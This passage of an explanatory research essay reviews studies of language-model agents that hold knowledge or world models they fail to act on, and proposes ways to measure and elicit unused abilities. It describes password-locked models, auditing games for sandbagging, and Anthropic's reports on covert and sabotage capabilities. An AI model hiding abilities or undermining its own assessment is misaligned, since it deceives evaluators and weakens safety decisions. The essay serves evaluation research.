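In the paper's example, Gemma had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It calculated scores of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, and correctly gave all the other buttons infinite scores. It then wrote that green had the highest score, and that the other buttons were a priority but green was good enough for another try, and it pressed green. The press followed from this written conclusion, so the error came between the scores and the conclusion. Either the model failed to compare numbers it had just written, or it favored a button that had given high rewards over the one the algorithm required.

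Another test suggests that the problem is specific to exploration. When the researchers made Gemma 2 27B try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the algorithm. It could use information about rewards but did not gather it on its own.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2 and 9 billion parameter versions with reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn high rewards more likely. Both versions earned higher rewards. With ten buttons, the share that the smaller one tried rose by 12 percentage points, and an extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share from 50% to 70%. Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they report comparing written scores with button presses only for the 27 billion parameter model, which did not have this training. The smaller models may have learned a habit of exploring rather than to act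 on their own calculations. None of the three was a frontier model in 2025.

### Separating a poor choice from a poor picture

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined a similar comparison with probes. The researchers studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid written as text. At every step, the prompt showed the whole grid and whether the model had the key. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions. They also made the model choose a move from each prompt without reasoning, to compare its decisions before and after reasoning.

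Their measure needs estimates of what the model represents and of its goals. Probes provide the first by turning activations into probabilities for where the agent is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. The researchers estimate the goals with inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a value to every state such that the agent's moves tend to lead to states with higher values.

Let V(s, a) be the value of the state that move a leads to from state s, and let E be an average over the probes' probabilities for s. When the agent makes move a, its regret is the value it loses compared with an agent that knows the true state and always chooses the best move:

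regret = E[maxₐ′ V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

This regret is the sum of two parts:

belief-action gap = maxₐ′ E[V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

value of information = E[maxₐ′ V(s, a′)] − maxₐ′ E[V(s, a′)]

The agent loses the first part by not making the best move given its own picture, and the second because that picture is uncertain. Suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the agent is in cell A and 30% that it is in cell B.

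| | Value of moving up | Value of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| In cell A (70%) | 6 | 2 |
| In cell B (30%) | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.9 |

If the agent moves right, the belief-action gap is 4.5 − 2.9 = 1.6. An agent that knew its position would move up from A and right from B, for an average of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7, so the value of information is 5.7 − 4.5 = 1.2. The regret is 5.7 − 2.9 = 2.8, of which 1.6 comes from the agent acting against its beliefs.

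In the experiment, the average belief-action gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, while the value of information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. But the probes' estimates became less precise. In states not used to train the probes, the share of exactly correct positions fell from 35% to 13%, and the share within one step of the true position fell from 96% to 61%. In one recorded decision, for example, the probes' estimate of the agent's position was nearly certain before reasoning, but the move had a regret of 2.386. After reasoning, the estimate was much less certain, and the regret was 0.205. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with a model's picture without making the picture sharper.

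The lower precision does not show that the model's picture got worse. The second set of probes read the last three tokens of the reasoning, and the model had usually chosen a move by then. It no longer needed to represent its position at those tokens, and it could still get the position from the grid in the prompt.

The fall in the gap is also hard to interpret because the gap depends on the fitted values, which predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after it. Guessing among four moves would predict 25%. If the values barely describe the model's goals, a move that looks like a mistake may not be one. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so they may be on different scales. The gap's share of the regret, which does not depend on scale, fell from 69% to 46%, but part of that fall comes from the less precise position estimates, which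 raise the value of information.

More direct evidence comes from asking the model about the grid. In three cases where it tried to walk into a wall, it correctly said in a separate run that the way was blocked. These three cases were selected because the model had failed, so they can't show how often this happens. The researchers also tracked which move the model preferred as it reasoned, and found 161 points where it switched from a best move to a worse one. At 66 of these points, its answers about neighbouring walls, the key and the door were all correct before and after the switch. But knowing which neighbouring cells are walls is not enough to find the way to the goal, so the model may have had an accurate picture of its surroundings and planned its route badly.

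### Replacing the reasoning and editing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then tested what controls the model's choice of move. They combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The model gave 60% to 67% of the probability to the move that matched the inserted reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made from that prompt. Telling the model to disregard this reasoning changed its choice in only 6% of cases.

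Adding a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was the correct move could have a similar effect. If the model had given a probability below 70% to the move it would eventually have made without the claim, it switched to the suggested move every time. Even when that probability was 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A similar sentence that named no move changed its choice in about 10% of cases.

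The prompt always contained the correct grid, but the model mostly followed written reasoning that belonged to a different position. That reasoning therefore had a strong effect on the action, which is evidence against it being just for show. The reasoning could still leave out other influences on the choice.

Editing activations had much less effect. A non-linear probe predicted how settled the model was on a move from the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, with a correlation of 0.77. Adding a direction associated with a particular move made the model choose that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations at those 12 tokens with activations from another decision produced the other decision's move in 21% of cases.

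This contrast is less surprising given that the probe predicted how settled the model was, not which move it preferred. The edits also left the earlier reasoning in place for the model to use, whereas transplanting the text replaced all of it. As with other failed edits, the result doesn't show that the model doesn't use the activations, and Okcu and colleagues had no edit known to work in this model for comparison.

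### Inventory management with a fair reference player

Realistic tasks rarely have a known best action, so it is hard to tell whether an agent that did badly misread the situation or responded badly to it. Some benchmarks compare agents with a reference player that can see hidden information, which does not separate the two problems. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) built a task in which the reference player sees only what the agent sees.

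The agent manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions change over time, including demand, port congestion and whether the Suez Canal is open. Every week the agent gets a report with noisy signs of these conditions, such as waiting times at the port. It then places an order and must explain its decision in writing. Sea freight costs about $4 a unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 a unit and takes one week. Every unit of unmet demand costs $20.

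The reference player works in four steps each week:

1. It uses the same report to update its probabilities for each hidden condition.
2. It simulates about 200 possible futures from those probabilities.
3. It calculates what each of a small set of actions would cost in those futures.
4. It takes the cheapest action.

A simpler player ignores all the signs and orders enough to bring stock up to a fixed level. An agent's skill is the share of the cost difference between these two players that it saves:

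skill = (simple player's cost − agent's cost) / (simple player's cost − reference player's cost)

In one run, the simple player spent $9,101, the reference player averaged $6,932, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Claude therefore saved $562 relative to the simple player, compared with the reference player's average saving of $2,169, which gives it a skill score of 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. An agent with a negative score would have spent less by ignoring the signs.

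In July 2026, Deb and Krishnan tested four models on the same 50 scenarios. Another language model read the weekly explanations and recorded which problems they named.

| Model | Disruptions named | Average delay, weeks | Average skill | Ran out of stock, disruption named | Ran out of stock, disruption not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
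| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

All four models named most disruptions, usually in the week they began, but their skill varied widely. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at control rather than at estimating the hidden state. Stockout rates alone don't show this. Models ran out of stock more often in weeks when they had named the disruption, probably because severe disruptions are easier to notice and do more damage. An empty warehouse can also result from an order placed weeks earlier.

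Claude Sonnet 5 responded too little in one scenario. It noticed congestion at the port in week 16. By week 22 it had no stock, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were on their way, even though the congestion was holding them up. It ended with four weeks of empty shelves. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded too much when the canal closed for two weeks. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more by sea, although demand was about 20 a week and 117 were already in transit.

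Both models detected the disruption, but the agent also has to predict how long it will last and when the delayed goods will arrive. The reference player has the exact probabilities with which disruptions begin and end, while the language models get only a description in words. Their world models may have been accurate about the present but poor at predicting what would happen next, in which case using them better would not have been enough.

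The detection rates may also overstate how well the models recognized disruptions, because they don't count false alarms. A model that named all six problems every week would detect every disruption immediately. The two models with negative skill were the quickest to name disruptions, so they may have raised more false alarms and spent money on them. Deb and Krishnan found that in the scenarios where Claude Sonnet 5 did worst, about nine in ten of its air orders coincided with a real disruption. They don't report this figure for Grok or DeepSeek.

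GPT-5.4 shows how a reasonable choice can look like a failure to act. It often identified spikes in freight rates without fixing its rate, and quality problems without paying for an inspection. But fixing the rate during a spike locks in a high price. Even at the worst defect rate of 6%, a batch of 20 units contains 1.2 defective ones on average, and each costs $15 to rework and at most another $20 in lost sales. An inspection recovers about 70% of defective units, so it would save at most about $29 on average, less than its $40 cost. GPT-5.4 also had the highest skill of the four.

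STOCKTAKE is still some of the best evidence on recent models, since all four models it tested did worse on average than a player with the same weekly reports. The models came from leading developers, although OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5, and newer models have since replaced several of them. Each model played each scenario only once.

### Tools that models say they need

An agent often has to decide whether to use a tool, such as a search engine or a database. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested this decision with 1,076 tasks. Some tasks, such as finding today's weather, required tools. Others, such as translating a sentence, needed only the model, and the rest combined both kinds. The researchers asked each of 18 models which tools a task needed, without letting it do the task. Separately, they let the model do the task and recorded which tools it used.

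Li, Yue and colleagues define the gap as the share of tasks on which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share on which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that required tools, the gap was 42.6 percentage points (43.9 − 1.3) for the version of Qwen3-235B without thinking and 2.0 points (4.3 − 2.3) for the version with thinking. They conclude that thinking mostly turns correct judgements into the matching actions.

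| Model | Tools needed: judged right, acted wrong | No tools needed: accuracy of judgement | No tools needed: judged right, acted wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | 43.9% | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 4.3% | 24.6% | 19.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | 10.3% | 29.2% | 23.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 6.1% | 44.7% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, thinking | 45.5% | 41.0% | 33.7% |
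| GPT-5, thinking | 20.7% | 94.2% | 38.9% |

Qwen's result, the most dramatic in the study, may reflect a tendency to answer "use the tools" whatever the task. Without thinking, Qwen correctly judged 99% of the tasks that required tools but only 8% of those that didn't. A model that always answered "use the tools" would get similar scores. If Qwen did this, it wasn't recognising which tasks needed tools, so it had no such knowledge to ignore. DeepSeek-R1's results show that thinking doesn't always remove the gap between judgement and action.

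GPT-5 provides better evidence. It could tell tasks that needed tools from tasks that didn't, with about 95% accuracy on each kind. Yet on 39% of the tasks that needed no tools, it judged this correctly and then used a tool anyway. It also acted against a correct judgement on 74% of the tasks that combined both kinds. For GPT-5.5, a frontier model from 2026, the corresponding figures were 45% and 57%.

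The mismatch in these figures could reflect a preference for checking answers, rather than models losing track of what they knew. The researchers asked which tools a task *needed*, and a model may check its answer with a tool the task doesn't need. The extra call takes time and money but may do no other harm. GPT-5 also generated the example solutions that the researchers used to select tasks, which may have made its own judgements look better. A stronger test would be to tell the model that every unnecessary call carries a penalty and see whether it still makes them.

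Some evidence suggests a similar split in activations. Deb and Krishnan describe a 2026 study in which linear probes could detect both whether a tool was needed and whether the model would use one, but the two directions diverged in later layers. This shows only that the directions differ, as they must in any model that sometimes acts wrongly, unless intervening on the direction for need fails to change the one for use.

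### Treatments that models name but do not choose

Such a gap could do serious harm in medical advice. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 2,005 decisions to make about cancer patients. Most came from treatment guidelines, and 419 came from published cases of colorectal cancer. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which were frontier models in early 2026, but they were tested on written cases rather than in a clinic.

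A scoring program compared each answer with the reference decision and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the correct next step. In 3.1% to 9.1% of the decisions, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the right step but the final answer wasn't fully correct. Zhang and colleagues call these failures of decision rather than gaps in knowledge.

The rate was highest in cautious models, led by Qwen 3.6-Plus. These models often listed the right treatment among several acceptable ones and then asked for more information. Listing the right treatment is weak evidence that a model knows it is the best one, because a model that lists three plausible treatments will often include the right one by luck. A model should be credited with that knowledge only if it ranks the treatment above the others when asked to choose.

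Asking for more information may also have been sensible. The paper describes its largest group of questions inconsistently, in one place as requiring a choice between permitted treatments and in another as requiring a request for more information, so it is hard to tell how many of the requests were mistakes. The models that committed more readily were not better overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, at 3.1%, but on the guideline questions it and GPT-5.5 each acted too early or without enough information in about 21% of cases, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models. Training a cautious model to commit more often could therefore close the gap but make its advice more dangerous.

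Even taken at face value, the gap accounts for a minority of the errors. Qwen 3.6-Plus gave a fully correct answer to only about 31% of the questions, so it named the right step in roughly one in eight of its other answers. None of the nine models gave a fully correct answer to 42% of the questions. In most of the failures, the models' reasoning never mentioned the right step.

### Simulators that agents rarely use

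An agent could also predict the results of its actions before it chooses one. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an external simulator to make these predictions. In four tasks that involved moving through a space or handling objects, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, where the agent could try an action without consequences. For questions about images, it was a video generator, which was less reliable.

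The nine models came from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, and none were Claude or Gemini models. GPT-5, the most capable of them, used the simulator at least once in 21% of the action tasks and in none of the image questions. Low use can make sense when a model can already solve the problem without simulating it, but GPT-5 won only 6% of its games of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, when it had no simulator. It used the simulator in only 14% of games when one was available.

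Some agents did better when they could simulate outcomes first. GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% in FrozenLake, where the agent has to cross a grid without falling through the ice, and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. The published rates imply about 64 games of each, so chance could explain part of these gains. Averaged over the four tasks, GPT-5 gained only one percentage point and GPT-5-mini gained two. None of the other models improved on average, and most did worse.

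Frequent use of the simulator didn't guarantee success either. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every task, and its average success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5-mini used it in 88% of its Sokoban games and won none of them. After a simulation, agents often kept making new plans or repeated the same actions. When the researchers forced agents to simulate before acting, success fell further.

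Part of this fall may come from the limit on turns. As Qian and colleagues describe the procedure, each simulated action uses one of the agent's limited turns, so an agent that has to simulate everything has fewer turns left for real moves. Giving simulations a separate allowance would show how much of the fall comes from this limit.

The simulator is external, so an agent that ignores it isn't ignoring a world model inside its own network. But in the action tasks, the experiment rules out inaccurate predictions as the cause of failure, which the other studies leave open. The simulator's predictions in these tasks were exact, and they were added to the agent's context as observations when it asked for them. When the agent still failed, it may have tried the wrong actions in the simulator, misread the results or failed to turn them into a plan. A more accurate world model would not fix any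 of these problems.

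## How the prevalence of unused world models could be measured

Researchers have found signs of unused knowledge in word grids, stored facts and agents, but no study shows how often it occurs in ordinary use. They mostly chose tasks for which they could establish the right answer, which isn't possible for many real requests. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* considered only facts that were hard to guess and unlikely to change, then discarded more than half of 5,000 candidates, mostly because a question was ambiguous. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, says it is very hard to ensure that test results reveal much about other settings.

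The published percentages have different denominators, so averaging them would be meaningless. Zhang and colleagues reported their gap as a share of all cancer decisions, while the probe result for Pythia-1.4B is a share of the model's errors on one artificial task. Most researchers also can't access the leading models' activations, so they usually can't tell whether such a model lacks a representation or has one but doesn't use it.

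### A protocol in seven steps

A study designed to measure prevalence could combine methods that researchers have so far mostly used separately:

1. Draw tasks at random from real use, and record how many have no right answer that anyone can establish.
2. For each remaining task, write down the state on which the right answer depends, before looking at the model's answers. Then write a second version with a small change that reverses that state.
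3. Run the model on both versions. Keep all the failures and a sample of the successes.
4. Train a probe for the state on other tasks, and compare it with probes on word vectors, on an untrained network and on random labels. Count the state as decoded only if the probe is right in both versions.
5. Edit the decoded state and see whether the scores of the possible answers change as they should. Choose the layers and the strength of the edit on successes, and compare it with random edits of the same size.
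6. Try to elicit the right answer, starting with the cheapest method.
7. Classify each failure. The state is absent if the probe can't decode it, inert if the probe can decode it but the edit has no effect, and misused if the edit has an effect but the original answer was wrong.

Behavioural tests such as those by Vafa and colleagues can't replace steps 4 and 5. Matsutani and colleagues came closest to carrying out the full protocol, but only on word grids.

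### Seconds or milliseconds

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to make a program wait 30 seconds before it retries a download. The project contains two functions, `wait` and `pause`. One takes a time in seconds, and the other divides its input by 1,000 first, so it takes milliseconds. The assistant has to use `wait`, and the right call is `wait(30)` or `wait(30000)`, depending on which function has that name. A second version of the task swaps the two names. Both versions contain the same words, so an average of their word vectors can't distinguish them.

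The numbers in this example are invented. The model writes the wrong number in 240 of 1,000 such tasks. A probe on the activations at the word `wait` in the call identifies the correct unit in both versions for 96 of the 240 failures, or 40%.

This 40% needs correcting because the probe makes two kinds of error. It misses some units that the model represents. Researchers can estimate how many from tasks where the model writes the right number in both versions. The model must have distinguished the units in these tasks, since a fixed habit would get one version wrong. Suppose the probe passes on 80% of them. The probe may also pass when the model has not worked out the unit, for example by detecting which function came first in the file. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by using a probe on an untrained network. Suppose that probe passes on 20% of tasks.

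Let q be the share of failures in which the probe passes, s its pass rate when the model represents the unit, f its pass rate when the model does not, and p the true share of failures in which the model represents the unit. Then

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

p = (q − f) / (s − f) = (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.33

The model represented the unit in about 80 of the 240 failures. Of the 96 passes, 64 were genuine (80% of those 80) and 32 were false (20% of the other 160).

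The researchers then edit the unit in these 96 cases, and the scores change as expected in 18 of them. If the edit detects 90% of use, the model used the unit in 20 of the 64 genuine cases and left it unused in 44. The probe found only 80% of the cases in which the model represented the unit, so dividing both counts by 0.8 gives 25 misused and 55 inert cases.

| Class | Raw count | Corrected count | Share of failures | Share of all tasks |
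|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 144 | 160 | 67% | 16.0% |
| Inert | 78 | 55 | 23% | 5.5% |
| Misused | 18 | 25 | 10% | 2.5% |

Without the correction, the researchers would have overestimated the number of inert cases by about 40%. The correction assumes that the probe detects inert and misused units equally well, and that editing a falsely decoded unit has no effect.

Even with 240 failures, chance alone gives p a 95% range of roughly 23% to 44%. Errors in s and f may matter more, because the researchers measured s on successes and f on an untrained network, not on the failures. If the model represents units more weakly when it fails, s might be 60%, and p would rise to 50%. If a trained network carries more misleading traces than an untrained one, f might be 30%, and p would fall to 20%. When s and f are close, the probe can't provide a useful estimate.

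To estimate the rate across all use, researchers would repeat this for other kinds of state and weight each result by how often that kind occurs in real requests. They would also have to account for the requests they could not test. Suppose they can test 30% of requests and find inert failures in 5% of those, which contributes 1.5 percentage points to the overall rate. If the model fails on 20% of the remaining requests, inert failures there could add 0 to 14 percentage points, so the overall rate is between 1.5% and 15.5%. This range excludes cases where the model has an inert representation but gets the task right in another way.

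### Whether an ability was revealed or taught

Suppose that fine-tuning on 50 corrected examples raises the assistant's accuracy from 76% to 95%. The model may have already represented the units before fine-tuning and then learned to apply them, or fine-tuning may have taught it to work them out.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that neither the size of a gain nor the type of training shows whether training elicited an ability or created it. They define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can produce in practice with a limited budget for sampling and search. Training elicits an ability if it makes behaviours within that support more likely, and creates one if it adds new behaviours to the support.

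A very large gain can come from elicitation alone. Reinforcement learning often penalises a model for moving far from its original probabilities p₀. If R(y) is the reward for answer y and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best the training can do is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of producing the right solution to a hard problem, right answers earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the right solution by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to 96%. The original model could already produce this solution, and had a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 attempts.

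Researchers can therefore look for a hidden ability by sampling many answers before any training. This works for a long proof or program, which a model is unlikely to get right by luck. It would reveal little about `wait`, because only two numbers are plausible and repeated guessing would soon produce both.

### Models trained to hide an ability

To test elicitation methods, researchers need models that definitely have an ability they don't show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by fine-tuning seven-billion-parameter networks to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

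Under one definition, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For translating French words, a prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator would be reasonable, but one that includes a French dictionary would not.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice exam questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Fine-tuning on one subject usually restored performance on others too, even when each subject had its own password.

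The method failed in several cases. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model often performed far worse than it did with the password, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Rewarding right answers without demonstrations worked only if the locked model sometimes produced good answers that training could reinforce, and in maths it rarely did. Small networks that had the lock from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples as networks that acquired it later.

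These results probably make elicitation look easier than it would be for an unused world model. A locked network can already do the whole task, and training only has to remove the condition. A network with an inert representation may lack the computation that connects the state to the answer. Fine-tuning would then both reveal the state and teach the model to use it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by mixing models that hid their abilities with honest ones. One team made the models and another tried to tell them apart. Training on a single demonstration again restored the hidden performance, but it also raised some honest models' scores. In one case it raised a password-locked model's score by much more than the password did, so the gain was a poor measure of how much the model had hidden. Changing the prompt was unreliable, and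 probes for deception raised false alarms over harmless writing habits.

A single example can also teach a model how to do a task. In the tic-tac-toe task, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration, even if it had no hidden understanding of the game.

### Measuring how much the training had to supply

Later work measures how much information a model takes from its training examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, proposed adding up how much worse the model predicts each new example than it will once training is over:

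EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The loss is −log₂ of the probability the model gives the right answer, so at a probability of 50% the loss is one bit.

Suppose two models start by guessing between two answers, train on 100 examples and finish with a loss of 0.1 bits per example. The first reaches that level after one example, so its total loss above the final level is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100 examples, so its total is about 45 bits. Both have the same accuracy before and after training, but the first got far less information from the examples, which suggests that it already had most of the ability.

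*Bits That Count* reports that, in its experiments, bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands could recover 95%.

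The measure has known confounds. A model may use its first examples to learn the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. The total also depends on the training algorithm, so comparisons should use the same algorithm.

A low total is also weak evidence when there was little to teach. If every `wait` function in the training examples takes milliseconds, the model can learn that rule from about one bit. But specifying which of 16 words is in which cell of a grid takes about 44 bits, so a model that places them all correctly after learning only one bit from the training examples must have got the layout from somewhere else. Researchers can rule out the simple rule for `wait` by varying the time unit between projects and testing the model on new projects.

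Researchers would still have to find out whether training improved the model's representation of the unit or its use of that representation. Probing and editing the model before and after training would help distinguish the two. If the probe is equally accurate both times but editing the unit has a larger effect after training, training has mainly made the model use the representation more. If the probe also becomes more accurate, training has probably improved the representation itself. Matsutani and colleagues compared prompts with and without demonstrations in this way, and the same comparison should work for fine-tuning.

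### What success with each method would show

| Method | Cost | What success suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder or rewording | One or two sentences | The model could already get the state and use it | The new wording gave away the answer |
| Thinking | Often hundreds or thousands of extra tokens per task | The model can work out the state in writing | It formed the state only as it wrote |
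| Demonstrations | Worked examples and longer prompts | The existing weights can connect the state to the answer | The examples showed the format or ruled out wrong answers |
| Fine-tuning on a few examples | A training run and permission to train the model | The model needed little new information | It memorised an answer or a simple rule |
| Fine-tuning on thousands of examples | More data and computation | The model can learn the task | Training created the state |

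A reminder such as "check which unit `wait` takes" is the best first test because it changes little. If the reminder works, the model can use the unit, although it may have inferred the unit only after being reminded. If only extensive fine-tuning works, the result gives almost no information about what the model had before.

Failure is harder to interpret. A reminder may fail because the model lacks the state, or because it can't connect the state to the answer. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations is a more demanding test, so its failure is stronger evidence that the ability is missing, provided the model learned from the demonstrations.

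### Who could run the test today

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the model's thinking. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities of possible answers or some activations. White-box access covers all activations and allows fine-tuning.

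| Part of the protocol | Developer | Outside evaluator | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample real tasks | Yes, subject to users' privacy | Only if the developer shares them | From public collections |
| Decode and edit states | Yes | Rarely on frontier models | On models with public weights |
| Use prompts, thinking and demonstrations | Yes | Yes, sometimes with the full thinking | Yes, but often without the full thinking |
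| Fine-tune | Yes | Seldom with full control | On models with public weights |

Developers have already carried out the hardest steps for other purposes. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Anthropic suppressed representations of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. A developer could use the same tools to edit a model's representation of a unit, a file structure or a medical history.

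Outside evaluators usually have black-box access, often for only a few days. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI gave some testers two to three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), and let some use models without safety filters or safety training. It also let several organisations read the models' thinking directly, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. This access is enough for most elicitation but not for probes, which need access to model internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes such access as "currently highly limited".

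Developers worry that deeper access would expose trade secrets. For instance, an evaluator who sees answer probabilities may be able to work out a model's size. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes secure hardware and a standard interface that would give evaluators signals from inside a model without revealing its weights. Such an interface could support this protocol if it let evaluators edit those signals as well as read them.

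In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside groups more access. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse model internals, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the terms differ between groups. For example, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research and must approve in advance which models Transluce can use. The assessments also focus on alignment and safeguards, so they are unlikely to produce an estimate of how common unused world models are in ordinary tasks.

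Academics could run the full protocol now on models with public weights, then use the results to interpret the behaviour of closed ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reminder fixes 70% of inert failures in open models and 20% of other failures. If the same reminder fixes 40% of a closed model's failures, the earlier formula gives an inert share of (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20), or 40%. This estimate assumes that reminders work equally well in both kinds of model, which a developer could check on a small sample of its own model's failures.

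## What unused world models would mean for risk assessment

An estimate of how many failures come from inert knowledge would change how developers interpret a low test score. Before releasing a frontier model, they run capability evaluations to test what it can do, including dangerous tasks such as breaking into a computer network. Passing shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails might succeed with a different prompt, amount of thinking or set of tools, so the score is a lower bound on what the same weights can do. If inert knowledge caused some of the failures, the score could rise without anyone training a new model. Prompting alone can make a large difference, as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5 on small mazes.

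### How far a low score could rise

Suppose a model passes 15 of 100 tasks in a test of hacking ability. Inert knowledge caused 30% of the failures, and better prompts, longer thinking or light fine-tuning would fix half of those. These numbers are invented. Of the 85 failures, 25.5 come from inert knowledge and 12.75 are recoverable, so the score would rise to about 28. In general, if P is the number of tasks passed out of 100, i is the share of failures due to inert knowledge and r is the share of those that elicitation can fix, then

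new score = P + (100 − P) · i · r

| Share of failures due to inert knowledge | 10% of these recoverable | 50% recoverable | 90% recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 19 | 23 |
| 30% | 18 | 28 | 38 |
| 50% | 19 | 36 | 53 |

Suppose also that the developer will add stronger safeguards if the model can pass 25 tasks. If inert knowledge causes 30% of the failures, the model reaches 25 once elicitation fixes about two fifths of those failures, but if it causes only 10%, fixing all of them isn't enough. The choice of tasks adds uncertainty of a similar size, because a model that passes 15 of 100 tasks could plausibly have a true pass rate from 9% to 23%.

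The size of the correction also depends on the starting score. With the same 30% and one half, a score of 5 would rise to 19, while a score of 80 would rise only to 83. The correction is largest for models that seem incapable, whose developers are also the most likely to cite weak abilities as a reason for low risk. But a model that fails nearly everything probably lacks the necessary knowledge more often, so i should be lower for it.

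The formula also assumes that each failure has a single cause. Suppose instead that every task has 20 steps, that a mistake at any step ruins the task, and that mistakes are independent. A model that passes 15% of the tasks then gets each step right about 91% of the time. If elicitation removes 15% of its mistakes (half of 30%), it gets each step right 92.3% of the time, and its pass rate rises to 0.923²⁰, or 20%. The gain is smaller than before because many tasks still fail at another step after one mistake is removed.

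The value of r depends on who does the elicitation. Any user can rewrite a prompt, but the developer usually controls the fine-tuning of a closed model. A low score is less reassuring for a model whose weights have been published, because anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune it, including with methods that nobody has invented yet, and the developer can't take the weights back.

### Safety arguments that rest on inability

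A developer can argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable of serious harm:

1. To cause a catastrophe in a particular way, a model would need a certain ability.
2. The model fails tests of that ability.
3. So it lacks the ability.
4. So the risk is low, even if the model has bad goals or someone wants to misuse it.

Step 3 doesn't follow if inert knowledge could explain the failures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes this kind of argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Its first claim is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which are roughly the abilities a model would need to do harm unnoticed. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 had already claimed that the model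 could not undermine its own alignment assessment, citing the model's limited reliability on complex tasks.

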